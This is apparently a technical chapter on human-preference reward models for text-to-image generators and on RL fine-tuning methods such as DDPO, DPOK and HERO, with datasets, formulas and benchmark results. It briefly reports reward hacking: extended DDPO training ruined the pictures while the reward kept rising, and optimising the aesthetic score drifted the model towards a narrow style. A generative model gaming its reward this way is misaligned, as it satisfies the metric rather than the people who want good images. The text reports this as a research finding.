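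The room for improvement depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If the same share of annotators chose the majority's preferred image in every pair, agreement of 65.3% would put that share at about 77.7%, and a model that always picked the majority's choice would score the same. If instead everyone agreed on 30.6% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, agreement would again be 65.3%, but the best possible score would also be 65.3%. The true limit lies between 65.3% and 77.7%.

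This limit applies when each test label comes from one randomly chosen person. If the labels were the majority votes of a large panel, a perfect predictor of majorities would score 100%. A model could also exceed the limit by learning the habits of particular annotators who labelled both the training and test data. The limit may be somewhat higher on ImageReward's test set than on the 778 pairs, because the test prompts came from annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers.

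Later results suggest that the limit is nearer the lower end. In *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards*, Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to reason about each picture before rating it, and it reached 64.9% on ImageReward's test set. HPSv3, which is much larger than ImageReward and was trained on far more data, reached 66.8%. Noisy labels would explain why such different models score so similarly, although the models may also share weaknesses.

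Single annotators agreed with the majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than they agreed with one another. This is puzzling, because a majority should be easier to agree with. Xu and colleagues don't explain it, and all these agreement figures are rough because they come from so few prompts.

Agreement was much higher in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), where three annotators compared 400 pairs of pictures and could call a tie. When two annotators both chose a picture rather than a tie, they agreed 83.8% of the time. Agreement was 75.6% when ties counted as a third answer. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49.

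This doesn't show that people's tastes have become more alike. The 83.8% excludes many of the hardest cases because they could be marked as ties. Many prompts also asked for something checkable, such as a number of objects or a piece of text, and one of the two generators had been trained to follow such instructions.

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on which models generated the two pictures. *Human Preference Score v2* reports agreement for each pair of generators, ranging from 61.6% to 93.1%. It is highest for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker model. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0 it is 65.2%, almost the same as among ImageReward's annotators, who ranked only pictures from Stable Diffusion.

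### HPSv2: more generators and simpler prompts

HPSv2, the successor to the Human Preference Score, which was based on Discord choices, also learns from rankings by hired annotators. Its dataset, HPD v2, has 798,090 choices among 433,760 pictures. They come from nine generators and from the photographs in MS-COCO, so the model learns from more than the output of Stable Diffusion. Five of the nine generators appear only in the test set, to check whether the score works for generators that were not in the training data.

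The prompts are MS-COCO captions and prompts from DiffusionDB. Many DiffusionDB prompts are lists of style words. For example, 28.5% include "artstation", a website for artists, and 15.0% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Some combine contradictory styles, such as Renaissance painting and hyperrealism. The team had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as plain sentences, which are easier to judge but less like what users type.

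The 57 contractors, seven of whom checked the others' work, had no special training in art. One person ranked each group of four pictures in the training set, and ten people ranked each group in the test set. Their guide prioritized appearance even more than ImageReward's did. The more attractive and realistic picture should win even if the other matches the prompt better, and the prompt decides only when the two are about equally appealing. In one example, where the prompt is a cat with two horns, the preferred picture shows a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns, because the other cat is blurry and malformed.

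This rule probably helps explain why the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, scored 76.8% on the HPD v2 test set, ahead of ImageReward's 74.0%. (Liu and colleagues' survey gives the aesthetic predictor 72.6%.)

HPSv2 has the same design as PickScore, a fine-tuned CLIP, and reached 83.3%. The results for individual pairs of generators indicate that this figure measures agreement with the ten annotators' combined ranking. A single person agreed with that ranking slightly more often, 85.0% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, but that rate compares individuals, so it doesn't show that HPSv2 does better than a person.

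With this much data, freezing layers mattered less. The team's best version trained 20 of the 32 layers in CLIP's image encoder. Training 30 lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points, while training none lowered it by almost five points.

### HPSv3: many annotators for each pair

HPSv3 builds on this dataset. *HPSv3* describes 1.17 million comparisons among 1.08 million pictures, from three sources:

- New pictures for HPD v2's prompts, made with more recent generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.
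- 57,759 high-quality photographs from the internet, along with generated pictures based on their captions.
- 331,955 pictures from the image generator Midjourney, with the choices that its users made on Discord.

Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair from the first two sources. To qualify, they had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 sample pairs. The team kept only pairs with very high agreement, so the training data from these sources contains few close calls. The team reports average agreement of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2. HPD v2's own paper reports 78.1% for that dataset, so the two papers must measure agreement differently.

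HPSv3 uses the vision-language model Qwen2-VL in place of CLIP. For each picture it outputs a mean score μ and a spread σ, and it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both pictures' possible scores. If two means differ by 2, the higher-scoring picture's predicted chance of winning is 88% with no spread and about 73% with a spread of 2 for each picture. A surprising label has less effect on training in the second case. Modeling the spread raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points on four test sets. Network size mattered more. On HPD v3, the version with 7 billion parameters reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for the version with 2 billion.

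| Reward model | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

HPSv3 has the best result in every column and even beats PickScore on Pick-a-Pic's own test. But these accuracies don't show whether a model can tell if a picture matches its prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested this by giving reward models the same picture with a correct and an incorrect description, so the picture's beauty couldn't affect the answer. On two tests of spatial relations, ImageReward and HPSv2 scored between 48.9% and 52.0%, no better than guessing. HPSv3 scored 79.1% and 85.9%, but only 62.7% on a counting test.

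A similar vision-language model without preference training outperformed HPSv3 on all three tests, scoring 89.2%, 97.0% and 70.5%. Su and colleagues saw the same loss of ability when they trained another vision-language model on ImageReward's data. They attribute this to the training pairs, in which two pictures for one prompt usually differ in style and defects as well as in how well they match the prompt, so a model can predict most choices from looks alone. When they added pairs with one picture and two different prompts to the training data, the model improved on these visual tests without losing accuracy in predicting human preferences.

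HPSv3's data also covers subjects unevenly. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PosterReward* that characters make up 29.4% of it and graphic design only 9.9%. For their own poster reward model, they replaced human annotators with three vision-language models. They showed the models each pair of pictures twice, once in each order, because the models tended to favour whichever picture came first.

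*HPSv3++*, a 2026 successor, addresses two other weaknesses. It adds pairs in which both pictures come from the same advanced generator. These pairs are closer to the comparisons a reward model makes during training, when all the pictures come from one generator and may differ only slightly. Its annotators also judge each pair separately on how well the pictures follow the prompt and how good they look.

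## MPS and Z-Reward: a separate score for each quality

Suppose someone asks for a picture of two boats on a river. Image A shows both boats in flat grey light. Image B is far more beautiful but has only one boat. The annotator clicks on B, and the dataset records that B is better than A.

The label doesn't record that A followed the prompt better, so a generator trained on many such labels may learn to produce better-lit images that leave out things the prompt asked for, such as the boat. Two labels would record separately that A follows the prompt better and that B looks better. A developer who needs accurate pictures could then give the first label more weight without asking annotators again.

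### MPS: one model, four questions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, use a similar pair to argue for separate labels. They collected 918,315 pairs of pictures from nine generators and had three annotators judge each pair on four dimensions:

- **Aesthetics** covers composition, light, colour and style.
- **Detail quality** covers textures, blur, and distorted faces, hands and objects.
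- **Semantic alignment** is how well the picture matches the prompt, including the number and position of things.
- **Overall** is the annotator's general judgement, personal taste included.

The Multi-dimensional Preference Score, or MPS, is the reward model trained on these labels. This single network takes a prompt, a picture and a list of words describing the quality to judge. For aesthetics, the list is light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance and artistry. For alignment, it is quantity, attributes, position, number and location.

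MPS compares the prompt with this list and hides the prompt words that have little to do with the list. This happens in a cross-attention layer, where the picture's features draw on the words of the prompt. A hidden word gets an attention score of minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. In an example with an alpaca in a pink suit, the model attends to words such as "pink" and "bright" in the aesthetic setting, and to "alpaca" in the detail setting. Some short prompts contain no relevant words, so the last step also uses a summary of the whole prompt. The training loss is PickScore's, including its treatment of ties, summed over the four dimensions.

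The table shows how often each score agreed with the annotators on the team's own test set. The older models produce only one score per picture, so Zhang and colleagues compared that score with all four labels.

| Score | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% | 63.7% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| ImageReward | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% | 67.5% |
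| PickScore | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| HPSv2 | 73.9% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| MPS | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 74.2% |

MPS has the best result in every column, but it beats plain CLIP score on alignment and the aesthetic predictor on aesthetics by only about one point each. Neither of those two was trained on the dataset. The large gain is on detail, where no older score is far above chance. Most of that gain comes from telling the model what to judge. When no words are hidden, accuracy on detail falls to 58.8%, while overall accuracy barely changes.

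Training four separate models worked worse than training one. The separate model for detail reached 76.8%, more than eight points below MPS. Zhang and colleagues think a model generalises better when it learns from all the labels together.

The overall question is the hardest for MPS. A likely reason is that the answer depends on how annotators weigh the qualities against one another, and they differ in this even when they agree on each quality.

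MPS did much worse on a test in *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators compared 500 pairs of pictures, all made by Stable Diffusion XL. MPS agreed with the annotators 50.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. PickScore agreed 57.6% of the time and VisionReward's own model 59.5%, but with so few pairs the difference between those two could be chance. In four fifths of MPS's training pairs, the two pictures come from different generators, so MPS may have learned to recognize better generators more than better pictures. The test covered only overall preference, so it doesn't show how well MPS's separate scores would work on such pairs.

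### Detailed pictures and alignment scores

A score for alignment can also pick up things that have nothing to do with alignment. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scores built on CLIP or BLIP mark pictures down for containing more than the prompt mentions. They approximate CLIP's similarity between a picture v and a text t as

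similarity ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

where I(t) and I(v) are the amounts of information in the text and the picture, and I(v;t) is the amount they share. Say the text contains 4 units and the picture shows all of them. If the picture contains 9 units in total, the similarity is 4/√36, or about 0.67. If the artist adds a richer background and the total rises to 16, the similarity drops to 0.5, although the picture still shows everything the prompt asked for.

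The formula is a rough argument, but the scores move in the direction it predicts. Ba and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from short prompts and from versions to which language models had added detail. With the detailed prompts, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914, while the average aesthetic predictor score rose from 6.56 to 6.78. PickScore hardly changed (22.03 to 22.01), so training on human choices may already correct much of the problem.

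To fix this, they check only whether the picture contains what the text says. They divide the CLIP score by a threshold and cap the result at 1, so a picture that reaches the threshold gets full marks however much else it shows. A second model scores quality from the picture alone.

The reported accuracy of this pair of models, 88.8% against PickScore's 79.0%, is weak evidence. Each test example has three pictures: a loser and a winner from Pick-a-Pic, and a new picture made from an enriched prompt. Ba and colleagues ranked the new picture first without a vote. Their models also rank it first every time, but they could do this by recognising the generator that made it. When comparing the original winner and loser, the only pair a person judged, their models score 66.4% and PickScore scores 74.8%.

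A small user study is more convincing. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, and a generator trained with the two new models combined won 71.4% of the time against one trained with PickScore.

### Z-Reward: scores with examples

MPS's annotators rated every picture from 1 to 5, but its training data keeps only which picture in a pair had the higher rating, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a reward model from Alibaba and Nankai University, keeps the ratings themselves. Its four dimensions are alignment with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility.

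The annotation guide describes five score levels for each dimension. A 4 means one or two subtle defects, and a 3 means more obvious errors in the main subject or a visible loss of quality. Since people interpret words like "subtle" differently, each level also has 15 to 20 example pictures, and an annotator scores a new picture by finding the examples it most resembles. Annotators then compare pictures that have the same prompt and the same score, and raise or lower a score by half a point where they see a difference. The team kept revising the guide, adding difficult cases and replacing examples that turned out not to be typical.

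A reward model can't use this guide the way a person does. Vision-language models turn each picture into tokens, about 1,024 in this case. With four dimensions, five levels and 15 pictures per level, the pictures alone take up 4 × 5 × 15 × 1,024 = 307,200 tokens. The reward model would need the whole guide as context for every score, and training a generator requires a great many scores. The model also receives only one picture at a time, whereas the annotators could look at several side by side. Jin and colleagues therefore train it to reproduce the scores people gave using the guide.

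### From one score to a distribution

When a vision-language model writes a score, it first computes a probability for each score it could write. Z-Reward uses all of these probabilities to calculate an expected score. Suppose the model gives a picture a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. The expected score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. A second picture with a 30% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 10% of a 5 would get 3.8. If only the most likely score were used, both pictures would get a 4.

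Training begins with a large model, Qwen3.5-27B, which writes out its reasoning before it scores. It sees two pictures for the same prompt and produces several answers for each. A policy gradient rewards answers whose expected score is close to the human one:

reward = 1 − |expected score − human score| / (highest score − lowest score)

If the human score is 5 and the expected score is 4.2, the reward is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. Another part of the reward compares the gap between the model's scores for the two pictures with the gap between their human scores. This part is highest when the model's gap matches the human gap, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows. The team also trains the model directly on the human scores and gaps, which speeds up learning.

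Writing out the reasoning takes too much computation for the large model to be used regularly, so a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, learns to output the large model's distribution directly, in one token. Versions of the smaller model that reason before scoring write about 750 tokens per judgement. The table shows the share of pairs in which each version agreed with people on which picture should score higher.

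| Training | 27 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on human scores | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Policy gradient alone | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Policy gradient and direct training | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| Copying the large model's distribution | | 88.6% |

These figures come from the team's own test set, so they can't be compared with accuracies on Pick-a-Pic or HPD v2. Much of the large model's gain is on pairs with similar human scores. When the scores differed by more than half a point, even the untrained 27-billion-parameter version was right 95.4% of the time. The table also combines the effects of distributions and reasoning. When Jin and colleagues tested the distribution alone, rewards based on the expected score gave consistently better accuracy than rewards based on the written score.

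The distribution represents the model's uncertainty about the score, not how much people disagree. Jin and colleagues present visual preference as a spread of opinions, but most training pictures have one human score each, and only the test set has several.

Jin and colleagues then trained a generator on the four expected scores. Realism and aesthetics rose quickly, while alignment and physical plausibility took longer. Professional annotators compared the result with the original generator on 400 prompts without knowing which was which. The share who preferred the new picture was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the old one. That is a large improvement, but the original generator had no reward training, so the comparison can't show that four scores work better than one.

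### Marking the fault in the picture

A low score for detail still doesn't show whether the problem is a hand or a lamp. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the problems in 18,000 pictures from Pick-a-Pic, which became the dataset RichHF-18K. The annotators clicked on every spot that looked wrong or contradicted the prompt, and each click marked a small disc around that spot. They also clicked on the words of the prompt that the picture had missed, such as "two" in the boat example, and gave each picture four scores from 1 to 5.

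Three people annotated each picture. The team averaged their scores and the regions they marked, and took a majority vote on the words. The three scores were within one point of each other for about 85% of the pictures, but identical for only about 25%.

A model trained on this data predicts plausibility fairly well, and its scores have a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores. PickScore's correlation was 0.01, which suggests that deformed bodies barely affect its score. Part of the gap may arise because PickScore was trained to compare pictures for the same prompt, while this test compares pictures across prompts. The new model was much worse at finding missed words, catching only about a third of them, and about 61% of the words it flagged were correct. Its maps of regions that contradict the prompt were also poor. Liang and colleagues suspect that the labels are the cause, since it's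 unclear where to click when an object is absent.

The predictions were still good enough to improve a generator. The team had Muse, which isn't a diffusion model, make eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts, then fine-tuned it on the best ones that passed a threshold for plausibility. Six people compared the two versions on 100 new prompts and judged the fine-tuned version's pictures more plausible in 52% of cases and less plausible in 17%. Muse could also repaint just the regions that the prediction model had marked. Kordzanganeh, Keshvary and Arian (2024) go further in *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models*, giving each pixel its own reward during training.

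### Different people, different scores

Separate dimensions don't help when two people disagree about beauty itself. If one user prefers A and another prefers B, a shared reward model can do no better than predict a tie. A personalised reward model, r(c, x, u), also takes a description of the user, u, which is usually a list of numbers called an embedding. It can therefore give A the higher score for one user and B for the other. However, each new user has to supply some choices or other information before the scores can fit them.

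*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to limits on harmful content. A medical teacher may need anatomical pictures that a parent would want to block. The team invented 1,000 users with attributes such as age, religion and health, and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini infer what each would want to ban. Each training pair contains a safe picture and an unsafe one. When the prompt asks for unsafe content, the safe picture is marked as preferred for users who ban that kind of content, and the unsafe one for users who allow it. A small added module feeds the user's embedding into the generator and makes generation about 6% slower.

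On one set of risky prompts, 58% of the pictures from the unmodified Stable Diffusion XL counted as inappropriate. With the modified model, the share fell to 39% under the most permissive of five test profiles and 9.6% under the strictest, though the strictest profile also lowered the aesthetic score from 6.05 to 5.51. For users who weren't in the training data, 65% of the modified model's pictures respected the user's limits, compared with 54% for the best alternative, which combined a safety-trained generator with rewritten prompts.

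GPT-4.1-mini judged that last test and had also generated the users' preferences. Human experts agreed with its judgments reasonably well, but no real users took part. A guess about what a religious or depressed person wants to see can easily be a stereotype. Lei and colleagues recommend letting people set their own limits, along with minimum restrictions that no user can switch off, for content such as images of child abuse.

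### Labour, overlap and weights

Detailed labels take a long time to collect. Those in RichHF-18K took about 3,000 hours, or ten minutes per picture for its three annotators combined. At that rate, labeling the roughly one million pictures in Pick-a-Pic v2 would take about 170,000 hours. Ratings are quicker, but the MPS dataset includes about 22 million of them because three people rated both pictures in every pair on four dimensions.

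The qualities also overlap, which makes it hard to weight them separately. VisionReward replaces the single score with 61 yes-or-no questions about things such as blur and serious errors in the hands. A vision-language model answers nearly all of them, and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. Xu and colleagues fitted the weights to 44,000 human choices. Every weight should have been positive, since a "yes" always means something good, but some came out negative. Sharp pictures, for example, also tend to have fine details, so the fit can't separate the effects of the two on people's choices and may give one too much weight and the other too little. The team set the negative weights to zero.

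The remaining weights are easy to read, which is an advantage over a single opaque score. Whether the picture shows what the prompt describes has a weight of 2.354, more than all the other questions combined. "Is the image completely safe?" has a weight of zero. The four safety questions add up to 0.027, so a picture that fails all four still has a predicted 49.3% chance of beating a rival that passes them and is otherwise equal.

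People surely care more about safety than that. Nearly half of the 44,000 choices came from ImageReward's annotators, who were instructed to put harmlessness ahead of matching the prompt in most cases. More likely, few pairs contained a harmful picture, so safety seldom decided the choice. Weights fitted to past choices reflect what varied in the data as well as what people value, so a developer who wants safety to count has to set that weight by hand. Jin and colleagues must also decide how to weight Z-Reward's four scores, and they say only that the rule for combining them depends on the task. Arena's 2026 training run also had to combine users' votes with checklists.

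Xu and colleagues also tried to avoid choosing weights between dimensions. They trained a generator only on pairs in which one picture was at least as good as the other on every dimension, so that no choice of weights could reverse the result. Of about 1.77 million possible pairs, 760,000 passed. The two pictures of boats would not pass, because each is better than the other on some dimension. A generator trained this way therefore gets no guidance on whether to give up the second boat or the beautiful light.

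## DDPO and DPOK: treating each denoising step as a decision

A reward model's score for a finished picture doesn't show how to change the network that made it. The simplest way to use the score is to generate many pictures, score them, and train the generator on them as usual, but with more weight on those that scored well. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

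### Reward-weighted training

Lee and colleagues wanted the generator to get numbers, colours and backgrounds right, so they used prompts such as "two green dogs in a city". Two people marked each of 27,528 generated pictures as good or bad, depending on whether it matched its prompt. They could skip hard cases. When the prompt specified only a colour, 70.4% of the pictures were good, but when it specified only a number, 34.4% were. The team trained a reward model on these labels, then retrained the generator with the loss

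L = −average of [r(c, x) · log p_θ(x|c)] − β · average of log p_θ(x|c)

The first average is over generated pictures and the second over real pictures like those in the generator's original training data. The second term keeps the model from forgetting what ordinary pictures look like. It made a clear difference to FID, where lower is better:

| Data used for retraining | FID | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
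| None (original model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled pictures | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and 16,000 unlabelled pictures | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| The same, with 625,000 real pictures | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Nine people then compared the retrained model with the original on 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the retrained model followed the prompt better. But some of its pictures had garish colours or duplicated objects.

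Selecting the model's best pictures worked nearly as well as retraining it. Lee and colleagues had the original model make 16 pictures per prompt and kept the four with the highest reward. The retrained model's pictures beat these in 20% of comparisons on following the prompt and lost in 10%, again counting only comparisons where at least seven people agreed. On image quality, they won 3% and lost 20%. But selection doesn't improve the model, so it has to be repeated for every new prompt.

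Reward-weighted training only approximates the goal of a high average reward on the new model's pictures. Suppose the old model makes two kinds of picture equally often, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. The weighted loss is lowest when each kind's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its reward, which gives 75% and 25%. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.75, but a model that made only the better kind would reach 0.9. Generating new pictures and training again would give 90% and 10%. Lee and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pictures, so their model learned to imitate the old model's better pictures.

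The loss also contains log p_θ(x|c), which nobody can compute for a diffusion model, so in practice the program uses the usual denoising error, weighted by the reward. That error comes from a bound on the probability, so even the 75% in the example is only an approximate target.

### A decision at every step

In May 2023 two teams independently published a way around both problems. Black and colleagues called their method denoising diffusion policy optimisation, or DDPO. The other method comes from Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*. Both treat denoising as a decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts step by step and receives rewards. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) sets out the correspondence in current notation:

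- The **state** is the prompt c, the step number t and the noisy picture x_t.
- The **action** is the next, slightly cleaner picture, x_(t−1).
- The **policy**, which is the rule for choosing actions, is the model's own distribution p_θ(x_(t−1)|x_t, c).
- The **reward** is zero until the last step, which yields r(c, x_0).

This description changes nothing about how the model makes a picture. Its advantage is that the program can compute each action's probability density exactly. The density of a whole trajectory is the product of these and the density of the starting noise:

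p_θ(x_0, …, x_T|c) = p(x_T) · p_θ(x_(T−1)|x_T, c) · … · p_θ(x_0|x_1, c)

The average reward is an integral over all trajectories, each weighted by this density. To raise it, training needs its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ. Two facts make that possible. The gradient of any density p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of the integral is again an average over trajectories. And the logarithm turns the product into a sum, from which the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on θ. The result is the policy gradient:

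∇ average reward = average of [r(c, x_0) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_(t−1)|x_t, c)]

The formula doesn't include the probability of the finished picture. The program generates a batch of pictures with the current model, stores every x_t along the way, scores the pictures and averages the expression in brackets. The reward model therefore scores what the model in training actually produces. The score can be any number, including a file size or a person's click, because the formula doesn't use the gradient of r.

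### One step with numbers

Consider a single step for a picture with only one value. The network's mean for that value is μ = 0, the standard deviation is σ = 0.5, and the sampler happens to draw 0.3. The log-probability of a draw a is

log p(a) = −(a − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

and its gradient with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², here 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. The gradient is positive because a higher mean would have made 0.3 more likely.

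The update then multiplies 1.2 by the advantage, which is how much better the finished picture scored than comparable ones. With an advantage of +1 and a step size of 0.05, the mean moves by 0.05 · 1.2 = 0.06, towards the value drawn. With an advantage of −1, it moves by −0.06, away from that value. In a real model the mean has thousands of values, and backpropagation converts the desired changes in them into changes in the network's weights.

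The policy gradient as written uses the raw reward, and the advantage refines it. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward makes the gradient estimate much less noisy but leaves its average unchanged, because draws above and below the denoising step's mean cancel out. If two pictures have aesthetic scores of 5.4 and 5.6, raw rewards push the model strongly towards both. Subtracting the mean score of 5.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.1 gives advantages of −1 and +1, so the model moves away from the first picture and towards the second.

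DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, so an easy prompt's pictures don't all count as good. DPOK can instead train a second network to predict the final reward from x_t, and subtract that prediction from the actual reward. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", Fan and colleagues found that this raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

### Using a batch more than once

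Generating pictures is slow, so it makes sense to update the model several times on each batch. After the first update, however, the batch no longer comes from the current model. Importance weights correct for this. Each step's term gets multiplied by the ratio

ρ = p_θ(x_(t−1)|x_t, c) / p_old(x_(t−1)|x_t, c)

where p_old is the model that made the batch. In the one-value example, after the mean has moved from 0 to 0.06, the draw of 0.3 is about 1.07 times as likely as before, so its weight is 1.07.

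These weights become unreliable when the two models differ a lot, because a few steps with huge ratios can dominate the average. DDPO therefore borrows clipping from proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for training language models and game-playing agents. For each step it maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage. Once a good step has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain, and the same holds in reverse for bad steps. Fan and colleagues use ε = 0.0001 and make five updates per batch. Black and colleagues tried DDPO both with importance weights and with a single update per batch, and the version with the weights did best.

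### What DDPO could teach a generator

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with three kinds of reward. The first was the image's file size in kilobytes as a JPEG, which they either minimised or maximised. Every image was 512 by 512 pixels, so only its content could change the file size. File size has little to do with human preference, but it makes a clean test because it is exact and quick to compute, and because captions almost never mention it, so nobody can ask for a small file in a prompt. The second reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor's score. The prompts for both rewards were names of animals.

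DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted training when the models were rewarded for smaller image files, larger image files or higher aesthetic scores. This supports the argument about approximation, since the two approaches used the same rewards and differed in how they learned from them. The higher rewards don't show that people would like the pictures better. The model trained on the aesthetic score drifted towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings, a style that reflects which images the predictor scores highly as much as which images are beautiful.

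The third reward measured whether the picture matched the prompt, without any human labels. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a text-similarity measure called BERTScore compared the description with the prompt. The prompts paired an animal with one of three unlikely activities: washing dishes, playing chess or riding a bike. The original model often left out the activity. With training, the pictures showed the activity more often, but they also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suspect that animals doing human things appear mostly in cartoons in the original training data, so drawing a cartoon was the easiest way for the model to match the prompt.

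Both effects carried over to new prompts. The aesthetic training used prompts for 45 common animals, but its style also appeared in pictures of other animals and everyday objects. The model trained on three activities also improved on new animals, new activities, and combinations of the two. A developer therefore doesn't need to cover every prompt, but unwanted changes such as the cartoon style can spread the same way. Training for too long ruined the pictures while the reward kept rising, a case of reward hacking.

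### DPOK's penalty for drifting away

DPOK uses the same policy gradient and adds a KL penalty. Since nobody can compute the divergence between two models' finished pictures, Fan and colleagues replace it with something that can't be smaller:

KL(p_θ(x_0|c) ‖ p_ref(x_0|c)) ≤ Σ_t average of KL(p_θ(x_(t−1)|x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_(t−1)|x_t, c))

The average for each step is over the noisy pictures x_t that the model in training produces.

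The proof starts from the fact that the divergence between finished pictures is at most the divergence between trajectories, because a finished picture is only the last part of its trajectory and ignoring the earlier steps can't make two models easier to tell apart. The divergence between trajectories then splits into a sum over steps, because both models start from the same noise distribution and each step depends only on the current x_t.

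Each term in the sum is the divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread σ, which equals ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ²). In the one-value example, the mean moved by 0.06, so the term is 0.0036/0.5 = 0.0072.

The bound can be loose. If one step shifts the picture by 0.06 and a later step shifts it back, the finished picture may be the same as before, yet the penalty counts both shifts. Limiting the sum still guarantees a limit on how far the finished pictures can drift, which is the penalty's purpose. Fan and colleagues also leave out the part of the penalty's exact gradient that accounts for how earlier steps affect the penalties on later ones. They report that training works well without it.

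### DPOK against supervised fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with supervised, reward-weighted training on four prompts: a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. They trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each prompt and method, using ImageReward as the reward and 20,000 pictures per copy. DPOK generated its pictures during training, whereas the supervised method used a fixed set from the original model. Both methods had a KL penalty, so the main difference was where the pictures came from.

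Supervised fine-tuning and DPOK both raised the ImageReward score, and DPOK raised it more. The supervised models' pictures had lower aesthetic quality than DPOK's and often had oversaturated colours. Eight people compared 160 pictures from each method, in sets of four. On average they preferred DPOK's for both matching the prompt and quality. Their preferences are better evidence than the scores, because ImageReward was the training target, but they cover only four prompts.

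In DPOK, the penalty mattered most for image quality. Without it, the model trained on the green rabbit could produce unnatural shapes and garish colours. In supervised training, the penalty made the pictures look better but generally lowered the ImageReward score. Fan and colleagues say the results differ because the supervised penalty compares the two models only on the fixed set of old pictures, while DPOK's compares them on pictures the new model generates.

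Another prompt shows how a reward can correct a bias learned from the original training data. Given the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is also a brand of bourbon. ImageReward gave those pictures low scores, and after training the model drew flowers. The average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Training on many prompts at once brought smaller gains:

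| Prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-COCO | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

These runs used 50,000 pictures each, and the scores are for the prompts used in training.

### HERO: a person in the training loop

DDPO accepts any number as a reward, so a person can supply the reward during training, as in *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In each round, the generator makes 64 or 128 pictures for one prompt, and a person marks each as good or bad and picks the best. A small network then learns a space in which the good pictures are close to the best one and the bad ones are further away. Each picture's reward is its similarity in that space to the best picture, and DDPO uses these rewards to update the generator.

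The similarity provides more information than the labels alone because it distinguishes pictures that were nearly the best from those that were barely good. On one task, the success rate was 91% with similarity rewards and 78% with rewards of 1 for every good picture and 0 for every bad one.

From the second round on, HERO also samples the starting noise x_T for new pictures near the noise that produced good ones, half of the time near the noise that produced the best one. Pictures with similar starting noise tend to resemble each other, so more of the next batch is useful for training.

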